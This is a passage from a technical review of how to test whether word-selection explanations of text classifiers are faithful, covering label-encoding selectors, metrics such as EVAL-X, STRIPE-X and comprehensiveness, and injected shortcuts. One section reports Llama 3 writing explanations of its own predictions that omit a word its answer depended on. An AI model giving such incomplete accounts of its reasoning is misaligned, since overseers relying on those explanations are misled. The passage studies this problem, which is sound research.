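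Nearly all the masks reveal something about the decision. For the 2016 model on IMDB, a classifier given only the mask, with no words, was right 69.1% of the time. Separate training, as in FRESH, didn't prevent this, because the classifier that scores the words still learns from the labels.

A result above chance doesn't prove that the predictor uses the mask. Negative reviews might contain more criticism toward the end, in which case a selector that picks words only for their meaning would still mark later words in them. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the mask.

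A result at chance doesn't rule out a code either, because a selector could mark a comma or a period in the same position. So in a second test, a classifier received the length of the selection and its counts of capital letters and of characters such as commas, periods and dashes. The same counts from the full text served as the baseline. For the 2016 model, accuracy rose from 51.2% with the full text to 57.8% with the selection on IMDB, and from 41.4% to 46.8% on AG News. By this measure, the selections revealed slightly more about the decision than the full texts did, but some of the gain may come from the length of the selection.

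### An evaluator trained on random subsets

EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, checks whether the selected features would predict the label for a classifier that hasn't learned to infer the label from which features were selected. It trains an evaluator on copies of the data in which a coin flip decides whether to keep or blank each feature. Because the blanks are random, the evaluator can learn only from the values that remain. The tester then gives it the selections. Retraining a classifier on the selections themselves, as the ROAR test does, would let it learn to infer the label from which features were selected.

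The table compares the accuracy of the model's own predictor with that of the evaluator on handwritten digits. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Method | Own predictor | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays with two possible labels, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. We would expect this drop if its single pixel contained hardly any evidence.

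The evaluator has to handle any subset of the features, which is hard to learn. To check how well their evaluator did this, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models on their artificial data, one for each subset of the eleven features. The evaluator's AUC scores were at most 0.03 lower than those of the separate models. Text is harder because it has many more features. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each of 145 words, about 72 remain, and the evaluator will almost never train on a selection of ten. A low score could then mean that the input was unfamiliar, not that the selection encoded the label. A tester could reduce this problem by varying the share of words kept in training.

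Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that selections can also encode the label and still score well on EVAL-X. They describe two simple schemes that can reach the best possible scores. One works out the label from the whole text, then marks the words that most strongly suggest that label when they appear alone. This is in effect a dominant selector. The evaluator can associate "disappointed" with a negative review without being trained on a code.

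### Testing whether the selection adds information

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. Let v be a set of positions and a the words in them. Let E_v be 1 if the selector marks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

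for selections that occur with positive probability. The right-hand side is what the words say about the label. The left-hand side is what we know once we also learn that the selector chose them. In the first example, half of the reviews that begin with "this" are positive, but all of those in which the selector marks "this" are. For "disappointed", the two probabilities of a negative label were 60% and 95%.

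A selector that marks the first word of every review doesn't encode, because it always chooses the same position, but its selections are useless. The definition therefore identifies only whether a selection hides information, and judging the quality of the selected words requires a separate measure.

Some sensible selections encode a little information about the label. Suppose a selector marks every critical word in a review and finds only "murky". Anyone who knows how the selector works can conclude that the rest of the review contains no criticism, which makes a positive label more likely than "murky" alone would suggest. Few readers would call this deceptive. For text, the amount of encoding may therefore matter more than whether there is any.

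Puli and colleagues use the definition to examine the tests. A test weakly detects encoding if its top-scoring selections never encode, and strongly detects it if every selection method that doesn't encode scores above every one that does. Their example has three independent coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with the same probability if c is 0. The dishonest selector marks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never marks c.

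ROAR removes the selected features and measures how well the rest predict the label. When c is 1, b and c remain, and they carry no information about the label without a. When c is 0, the same is true of a and c without b. The dishonest selection therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, although it leaves out c, which matters in every case.

The proof for FRESH is similar, but it assumes that FRESH deletes the selected features and predicts from the others. Jain and colleagues' version instead trains a classifier on the selected words. It would also fail to detect that the selection gives away the label, because the selected value in the example matches the label 90% of the time, which is the best accuracy any classifier could reach with all three features.

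EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average log-probability that an ideal evaluator assigns to the correct label. When the evaluator is given only a, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches a, which is the average of 0.9 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 0. The dishonest selection is right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3, or −0.44. The table compares this score with those of three honest selections.

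| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, together with a or b | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

An honest selection gets the top score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds for EVAL-X when the number of features is unlimited. But if the user allows only one feature, the dishonest selection scores highest. Such limits are normal for word selections because people want short explanations.

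The proof applies to log-probabilities, but Hsia and colleagues gamed the version of EVAL-X that measures accuracy, which gives full credit whenever the correct label is more likely than the others. In the example, the dishonest selection would reach 90% accuracy, the same as the best honest one.

STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ

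Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the selected values. It measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond what the values reveal, and it is zero only if the selection doesn't encode. For the dishonest selection in the table, φ is 0.10. Puli and colleagues use α = 20, which lowers that selection's score to −2.48.

A selection that doesn't encode can't have a STRIPE-X score below −H(y), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the text. For two equally common labels, this limit is −0.69. A score below the limit means that the selection encodes. A score above it doesn't rule out encoding, because the penalty for weak encoding may be too small to push the score below the limit. Raising α catches weaker encoding but also magnifies errors in estimating φ, which can make a selection look as if it encodes when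 it doesn't.

Estimating φ requires training another model to predict whether the selector would choose a given set of positions, both with and without the label as an input. This is manageable for a few features. Selectors for long texts may rarely choose the same positions twice, which would make φ much harder to estimate.

To test whether a particular classifier's explanations encode the label, a tester would use that classifier's predictions as the labels. Using the original labels would test the explanations against the data instead. A selection can pass one test and fail the other, since the classifier may rely on words that are not evidence for the original label.

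### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations that the language model Llama 3 wrote for its own predictions. They generated short texts in which one adjective described the writer's day and another described a film. Each text ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending corresponds to c in the example, because it determines which adjective applies to the film. They asked the model to predict the sentiment about the film and to list the words that mattered, including every word on which it had based its choice.

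One text called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". The model listed only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second. It must have used the ending to choose between the two, but it didn't list the ending either time. On more than 70% of the texts, the model listed the adjective that described the film and left out the ending. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69.

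A reader of these explanations would conclude that the model just looked for an adjective. Developers sometimes train smaller models on explanations from larger ones, and Puli and colleagues warn that a smaller model could learn to ignore the ending in the same way.

The test covers one model from 2024 and one artificial type of text, and the score uses only the model's five most common selections. It doesn't show how often language models do this on ordinary reviews. But the changed endings are convincing evidence even without a statistical score. Anyone can repeat the check with a newer model by changing words outside its explanation and seeing whether the explanation changes.

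### Remedies and what they leave open

REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, applies the idea behind EVAL-X during training. Its predictor learns from random subsets of features, so it can't learn the selector's code, and the selector learns to pick features that work for this predictor. REAL-X has an advantage on the EVAL-X test because the evaluator is trained the same way. Two radiologists, whose judgments didn't depend on the evaluator, also ranked REAL-X's selections first on nearly all of 50 chest X-rays, but their ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

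REAL-X can still choose features on the basis of others that it hides. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, its selections matched those of the dishonest selector at least 80% of the time on their artificial data, and every time on a similar task with pictures of cats and dogs. This is expected from the table, where the dishonest selection has the best EVAL-X score of any one-feature selection. Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless describe REAL-X as free of leakage. In their tests, it could select as many features as it needed, and it always included the one that controlled the others.

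*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) sets a stricter standard. A selector has label leakage if its choice of features reveals more about the label than the selected values do, and feature leakage if its choice reveals more about the hidden features than those values do. In the paper's example, two features are each 0 or 1 and the label is their sum.

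| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | The first feature is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The second feature is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The second feature is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Someone who knows this scheme can recover the label and both features every time, although the selector shows only 0.75 features per case on average. Without the scheme, learning that the first feature is 1 would leave labels 1 and 2 equally likely.

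Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that there is no leakage exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values it shows, so changing a hidden word must never change which words the selector marks. They calculate the best accuracy any selector could reach under this rule on a small artificial problem. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit, which is possible only with leakage.

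Their own method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. At each step it decides whether to stop or which feature to reveal next, using only the values it has already revealed. It can't undo a choice, so it never processes the features that stay hidden, and they can't affect the selection. On the artificial data with eleven features, SUWR always selected the feature that controlled the others, and it predicted the label better than the four other methods.

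The drawback is that SUWR has to make its first choice without seeing any of the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for a selector limited to one feature if every combination of feature values can occur. The center is a reasonable place to start in images of clothing, but the important word in a review could be anywhere, and SUWR would have to begin with the same positions every time. Even the simple rule "mark every article" breaks the no-leakage condition, because changing a hidden word to an article would change the selection. For text, the strict standard seems to rule out much of what makes word selection useful.

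Hide&Seek trains the selector and predictor together but replaces hidden features with random values instead of blanks. The predictor receives

z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

where m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature and r contains the random draws. Without blanks, there is no obvious pattern for the predictor to read. If the mask contains only zeros and ones and each draw fits the features that remain, Ellinson and colleagues argue, the predictor can't tell real values from replacements.

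In practice, they draw each feature separately, because drawing values that fit together is difficult. Hide&Seek still found the controlling feature in a median of 100% of cases on their artificial data, and in more than 99% even when the features were strongly correlated. It took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and more than an hour for INVASE.

Text would be a harder test because replacement words drawn separately would turn "lots of sediment" into something like "lots film the", and a predictor could easily learn to spot the replacements. The continuous mask is another problem because Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as selected only if its mask value is above 0.5, but an unselected feature with a value of 0.4 still passes part of its content to the predictor.

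Perfect random draws wouldn't block every code either. Suppose a word is equally likely to be "red" or "blue" regardless of the label. The selector keeps "red" in positive reviews and "blue" in negative ones, and otherwise replaces the word with a random draw. Half the time the selector keeps a word that matches the label, and in half of the remaining cases the draw matches by chance. The predictor therefore receives a matching color 75% of the time, with no indication of whether the word is original. A dominant selector could use "disappointed" in the same way.

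Another remedy, from Liu and colleagues, adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can select the period in a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give every label the same probability when it sees the attacker's selections. This method outperformed recent select-then-predict models on six text datasets. However, the attacker could also select genuine praise in a mixed review, and training would then weaken the predictor's use of real evidence.

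Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order of the steps in their predict-select-verify design. The predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then marks some words, and the predictor has to give the same answer from those words alone. The selector can't influence the original decision because it runs afterwards. But the check shows only that the marked words are enough to produce the same answer. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" could pass the check even if "Iran" had determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore present the marked words as supporting evidence and don't claim they are a complete explanation.

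The table lists the data on which each method's developers tested it.

| Method | Aim | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Prevent the predictor from learning a code | Artificial data, digits, chest X-rays |
| SUWR | Keep hidden features from affecting the selection | Artificial data, digits, images of clothing |
| Hide&Seek | Remove the pattern of blanks | Artificial data, credit records, digits, gene activity |
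| Attacker (Liu and colleagues) | Unlearn false clues | Six text datasets, two graph datasets |
| Predict-select-verify | Decide before selecting | Text |
| STRIPE-X | Detect codes | Artificial data, cat and dog images, generated film reviews |

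## Tests that delete, mask or keep words

Someone auditing a classifier that is already in use may only be able to submit texts and read the probabilities it returns. They can't inject a feature, because that requires training a new model on altered data. But they can remove words from a text and measure how the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that researchers now use most often for this. If p is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text x, and r is the selection, then

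comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full review of the cloudy beer. The probability falls to 0.40 when the tester deletes "cloudy", "sediment" and "washed", and is 0.90 when the tester keeps only those three words. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The three words alone give nearly the same probability as the full review, and deleting them changes the classifier's answer.

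These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference point. If a classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 on an empty text, a selection of no words would have a sufficiency of 0.05. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) therefore uses normalized scores, which allow a fairer comparison between models. In the earlier example, where the probability on an empty text is 0.50, the three words preserve (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 89%, of the full text's gain in probability over an empty text.

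When an explanation ranks words, DeYoung and colleagues compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME's rankings, 0.129 for attention's and 0.058 for random rankings. They did not compute these scores for select-then-predict models, which they regard as faithful by construction.

### Comparing a selection with random words

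Deleting any large part of a text can lower the model's confidence, so a fall of 0.55 supports the explanation only if deleting three random words causes a smaller fall. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each selection with 50 random selections of the same length. A selection's win rate is the share of these random selections that it beats at preserving the prediction.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, ranking the words by attention or by gradients and keeping the top 20%. When they deleted the other words, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method. They call these 18 explanations anti-faithful, but 16 of them had win rates between 40% and 50%. Most of these rankings were therefore close to random, which makes them poor explanations but not systematically wrong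 ones.

Selections that people find convincing don't necessarily do well on these tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that words marked by human annotators can score poorly on sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and that the scores depend on the model.

### When either of two words is enough

Zhou and colleagues object that deletion tests fail when a model needs only one of two words. Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so a tester who removes them one at a time concludes that the first one removed was useless. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective wouldn't change the prediction.

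They reply that comprehensiveness also covers removing several words at once. This table shows how far that helps. It assumes a text containing both "murky" and "cloudy", and a classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if it has enough evidence and 0.50 otherwise.

| What the classifier needs | Selection | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | murky | 0 | 0 |
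| Either word | murky, cloudy | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both words | murky | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both words | murky, cloudy | 0.45 | 0 |

Only comprehensiveness distinguishes the full selection from the partial one when either word is enough, and only sufficiency does when the classifier needs both. This is a good reason to report both scores, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In the first row, "murky" has a comprehensiveness of zero because the prediction would be the same without it, but the classifier may well have used it. A tester could look for substitutes by removing words in pairs, but a 145-word review has 10,440 pairs, and a word may have more than one substitute.

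Redundant words can also make the two scores rank selections differently. Suppose that either "murky" or "cloudy" is enough to raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and that "yellow" always adds another 0.05. Selecting "murky" gives a sufficiency of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0, while selecting "yellow" gives 0.40 and 0.05. So "murky" has the better sufficiency and "yellow" the better comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such scores has to be justified by what the explanation claims about the model and what people will use it for.

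Large language models can also make up for deleted words with what they learned in training. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests are unsuitable for these models because a model may ignore the text and answer from its own knowledge. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason that deleting sentences had a limited effect in its experiments. A small effect therefore doesn't show whether the model used the sentence before it was deleted, since the model may be able to answer without it.

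### When the altered text is strange

Most texts with words deleted or masked are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the texts the model was trained on. The predicted probability may therefore fall because the input is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

To show how much this can matter, Hsia and colleagues put a second model in front of a film-review classifier to detect whether an input was a full review, only the selected words, or a review with those words removed. Full reviews still went to the original classifier. The system gave the original label a probability of 0 when the selected words were removed and 1 when only those words were kept.

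This raised the comprehensiveness of selections based on attention from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for full reviews stayed the same. Even random selections reached 0.65, compared with LIME's 0.38 without the trick. These results show that a high score can come entirely from the model's behavior on texts it would never receive in normal use. They don't estimate the usual error, because an ordinary classifier has no such detector.

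Hase and colleagues point out that removing the words did cause the fall for this particular trained model, since the tester changed nothing else. But they think the scores are misleading because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model did not learn from that data how to respond to masked texts.

They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which the classifier never saw in that training, so its output depends largely on its starting weights and settings. Suppose two training runs produce models that agree on every real word, including a 0.95 probability that "murky" is negative, but give the mask token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. The comprehensiveness of "murky" is then 0.65 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

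A tester who can't retrain the model can still choose how to remove the words. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far the models' accuracy fell. Using BERT's mask token, or preventing the model from attending to the removed tokens, generally reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, replacing tokens with lists of zeros reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Averaging over likely replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But the loss of accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered text is to the model, because a fluent replacement can add new evidence.

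Whether a test deletes or replaces words can also reverse its result. Basu and Chakraborty repeated their deletion test, this time replacing the words with words from other texts. For one Llama model judging how two sentences relate logically, the win rate of attention fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. For a Qwen model on the same task, it was about 77% with both methods. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the explanation. Results that agree are stronger evidence than either result alone, but both kinds of altered text are unnatural and could bias the results in the same direction.

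Other tests weaken words instead of removing them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts the scores of each attribution method so that all methods retain the same expected amount of information. This prevents a method from doing well just because it leaves more of the text intact.

### Retraining after the words are gone

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-scoring words from every training and test text, then trains the model again. The altered test texts are no longer strange to the new model, because it trained on texts with the same kind of gaps. If accuracy still falls a lot, the removed words carried information that the remaining words could not replace.

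Redundancy is an even greater problem for ROAR than for comprehensiveness. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only one feature when another would predict the label equally well. Suppose every positive beer review contains both "crisp" and "golden", no negative review contains either, and the classifier uses only "crisp". A correct explanation marks "crisp", so the tester removes that word from every review. The retrained classifier learns to use "golden" and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails ROAR. It would have passed the comprehensiveness test, because the original classifier never learned to use "golden".

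Hsia and colleagues object more generally that the retrained model isn't the model the tester wanted to explain. ROAR is useful for studying a dataset, but it can't show what a particular model used. It also evaluates many explanations together, so it can't check the explanation of a single prediction.

### Training the model on masked texts

Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model for the test while training it on its task. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The tester can then examine the model that makes the predictions, rather than a separate evaluator as in EVAL-X.

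The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but the models kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy when tokens were missing. The differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared, so a result depends less on which one the tester chooses.

The explanations often scored worse on these models. With one search method, comprehensiveness on a question-answering dataset fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points out of 100. Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models score higher partly because of the test itself: removing words produces text unlike an ordinary model's training data, which makes it easier to find removals that push the model's confidence to an extreme. They therefore do not treat the higher scores as a reason to prefer ordinary models.

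Training on masked texts doesn't help an auditor who has a finished model. It also produces a somewhat different classifier, whose explanations don't apply to the one trained without masked texts. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random influences may remain. The masked training texts keep randomly chosen words, while a test keeps words chosen for their importance, so training only approximately matches testing.

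### Agreement with interventions, and valid interventions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns these concerns into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The definition applies to a stated set of interventions, such as masking any one token, and a stated tolerance ξ.

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention with an error of at most ξ.
- Validity: the model trained on inputs altered in this way, or its training otherwise prepared it for them.

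The invented scores for "cloudy", "sediment" and "washed" were 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. If the words' effects add up, removing all three should cause a fall of 0.34. The actual fall in the example was 0.55, so the prediction was off by 0.21. With a tolerance of 0.05, the scores would fail the agreement condition. If the classifier had never trained on texts with missing words, the test would also fail the validity condition, and even a perfect prediction would not have made the scores faithful.

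Steerling-8B, the language model in the paper, meets the validity condition for masking because it was trained to reconstruct texts with different proportions of their tokens masked. Most classifiers weren't trained on masked texts for their task, so deletion tests on them don't count as evidence of faithfulness under this definition.

A plain selection is difficult to judge by the agreement condition because it marks words as important without predicting a number. The tester must first turn it into a prediction, for example that removing all the other words will change the probability by less than 0.05. The result also depends on which interventions are in the set. If either "murky" or "cloudy" alone is enough to produce the model's output, an attribution that scores both words zero correctly predicts the effect of masking each one separately. It fails only if the set also includes masking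 both together.

### Checking the scores against known answers

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six faithfulness scores and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were the best at ranking relatively faithful explanations above random ones. They also needed less computation. But ranking explanations above random ones is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that the scores can correctly rank two serious methods.

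Zhou and Shah suggested that if these scores measure the quality of an explanation, one could search directly for the explanation with the best score. Their search starts by trying each word as the most important one. It keeps the 100 best candidates, tries every possible second word for each, and continues until it has ranked every word in the text. On film-review sentences, the search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME.

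They then tested the same methods on classifiers trained with injected words. The first two columns of numbers in the table are for an ordinary sentiment classifier, and the others give precision against the known words. In the "one label" column, only the positive texts have an added sentence. The gradient scores are L2 norms, and occlusion scores each word by the effect of deleting only that word.

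| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Added word, both labels | Added sentence, both labels | Added sentence, one label | Replaced words, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
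| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The direct search optimizes the deletion scores, so it naturally has the best ones. It also finds the added word every time, so optimizing the scores did not produce nonsense. But it does worse than LIME when both labels have an added sentence, and worse than both LIME and SHAP when the clue is a replaced word. The gradient method has by far the worst deletion scores of the real methods, yet it finds more of the added sentences than SHAP or integrated gradients.

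Zhou and Shah attribute part of the mismatch to the texts that deletion produces. If only positive texts have an added sentence, deleting it leaves a text like those the classifier learned to label negative. But if "the" means positive and "a" means negative, deleting "the" doesn't insert "a", so the classifier never receives the evidence for the negative label. Deletion scores are therefore more trustworthy when the clue is a word's presence than when it is a choice between words.

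The comparison is indirect because the deletion scores and the precision come from different classifiers, and because a classifier may need only part of an added sentence. Still, the table gives no evidence that a method with slightly higher comprehensiveness is better at finding the right words.

Hase and colleagues also searched for the selections with the best scores. Random search, which draws many random selections and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons while using a similar amount of computation. Their own method starts ten searches from random selections and accepts small changes that improve the score. On the question-answering dataset with an ordinary model, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points, compared with 52.0 for LIME. When a method chooses a selection for its score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the selection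 is faithful, so the tester needs another kind of check.

Comparing an explanation with another language model's list of important words measures plausibility, so it can't show which of two rankings is more faithful. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compared attributions with the words GPT-4.1 selected as important and also measured the effect of masking the top-ranked words. On negative reviews with a Qwen model, masking the words from integrated gradients lowered accuracy by 15.8%, against 10.8% for the paper's own method. But the paper's method found 69% of GPT-4.1's words, while integrated gradients found only 57%.

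None of the tests below needs a known answer, but the last three require retraining or a model whose training included altered texts.

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The model's output on altered texts | Selections that the prediction doesn't depend on | Used words that have a substitute elsewhere in the text |
| Sufficiency | The model's output on altered texts | Selections that are not enough for the prediction | Useless words in the selection, and used words outside it |
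| Comparison with random selections | Many more runs of the model | High scores that any selection of that length would get | Errors caused by the way of removing words |
| ROAR | The training data and repeated retraining | Selected words with information that the rest of the text lacks | What the original model used, if other words predict equally well |
| Deletion scores after training on masked texts | Control over the model's training | Lost evidence, with less influence from strange inputs | Used words with substitutes, and the behavior of the model without this training |
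| Agreement and validity | Numerical predictions and a model trained for the interventions | Attributions that predict the wrong effect | Interactions between words that the chosen interventions don't test |

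## From injected features to unknown ones and to large language models

Suppose a method ranks "zeroa" first in nearly every text that contains it, and a developer wants to use that method on a real classifier that may have its own shortcut. The feature in the test was a single exact word that determined the label, and the tester knew to look for it. A real shortcut may have none of these properties.

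A sentiment classifier might have learned that long reviews tend to be negative. Length isn't a property of any single word, so there is no correct word to select. Or the classifier might rely slightly on each of forty expressions common among users of one website. A faithful ranking would scatter them among adjectives with similar scores. The developer would have to notice the pattern by reading highlights from many reviews, whereas a tester's program only has to look up the position of "zeroa".

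A pass therefore supports only the claim that, with these settings, the method finds this kind of feature in this kind of model when the model relies on it heavily. A failure is harder to dismiss, because if a method misses a word that decides the label by itself, there is little reason to expect it to find a weaker clue of the same kind.

### Shortcuts the user does not expect

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations of image classifiers help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a signal, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to every image of one class.

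To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to new images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, they counted the network as relying on the signal. For comparison, they also trained networks in which fewer than 10% of the images switched for each of the three signals.

They then made heatmaps of images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity score is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Guided backpropagation, in the last column, is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

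| Task | Does the network use the tag? | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

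The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. For dog breeds, the gradient map resembles the ideal map more closely when the network ignores the tag. These similarities between pictures don't measure how often a person would raise a false alarm, but they do show that a highlighted tag is weak evidence by itself that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

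Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on ordinary images, to imitate a user who has no images with the signal. For three of the four methods, the two kinds of network gave maps with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But separately trained networks can produce different maps for many reasons, and a developer with one suspect network has no clean network to compare it with.

Their experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. All of them rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only one group was warned about possible spurious signals. With or without the warning, participants who saw only predictions gave the defective model a median rating of 4, and those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, compared with 4 for a sound model. The maps seem to have raised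 some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the model.

The only group with a median rating of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user names, and a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to name it.

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to text. It would be fairly easy to repeat their study with word selections. One person would plant a word, and another, who doesn't know the word, would read the selections from fifty reviews and try to work out the rule. This would measure whether a reader can discover a shortcut, which precision and mean rank do not.

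### A trial run on a known feature

Despite these limits, there is a good case for a trial run before anyone explains the real model. Sarpong and Commey recommend the basic procedure for debugging text classifiers: inject a known shortcut, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which kind of shortcut is a concern, such as a single name or a phrase like "3 out of 10".
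2. Train a copy of the classifier on data with an injected shortcut of that kind, and confirm that it uses the shortcut.
3. Run the planned explanation method on this copy, with the same settings as for the real model.
4. Run it on the same texts with a copy that never learned the shortcut.
5. Inspect the real model only if the explanations differ clearly between the two copies.

The order matters because a developer who starts with the real model will be tempted to choose the method whose highlights look most plausible.

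Step 4 prevents the common mistake of ignoring false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers rely on a certain name, and a method puts that name among the top five words for 90% of the classifiers that use it and 40% of those that don't. The method will flag 9 classifiers correctly and 36 wrongly, so only 20% of its alarms are right. If the false alarm rate were 2%, about 83% would be right. A trial without the second copy would measure only the 90% figure, which is the same in both cases.

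The main objection is that the trial may be too easy. A developer can make it harder by injecting the feature into fewer texts or by weakening its link to the label, and continue until the method fails. This gives a rough idea of how strong a shortcut must be for the method to find it. But as the link weakens, it becomes less certain which words the explanation should mark.

If a developer already suspects that the real model relies on a particular feature, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the feature and explaining the class it points to. For example, to check whether a toxicity classifier relies on the name of a religious group, a developer would explain the "toxic" score of comments that contain the name. Explanations of comments without the name could not mark it, however much the classifier relied on it.

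### When the output is a text

A classifier produces one label, but a generative language model writes an answer one token at a time. With x as the prompt and y₁, …, y_T as the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

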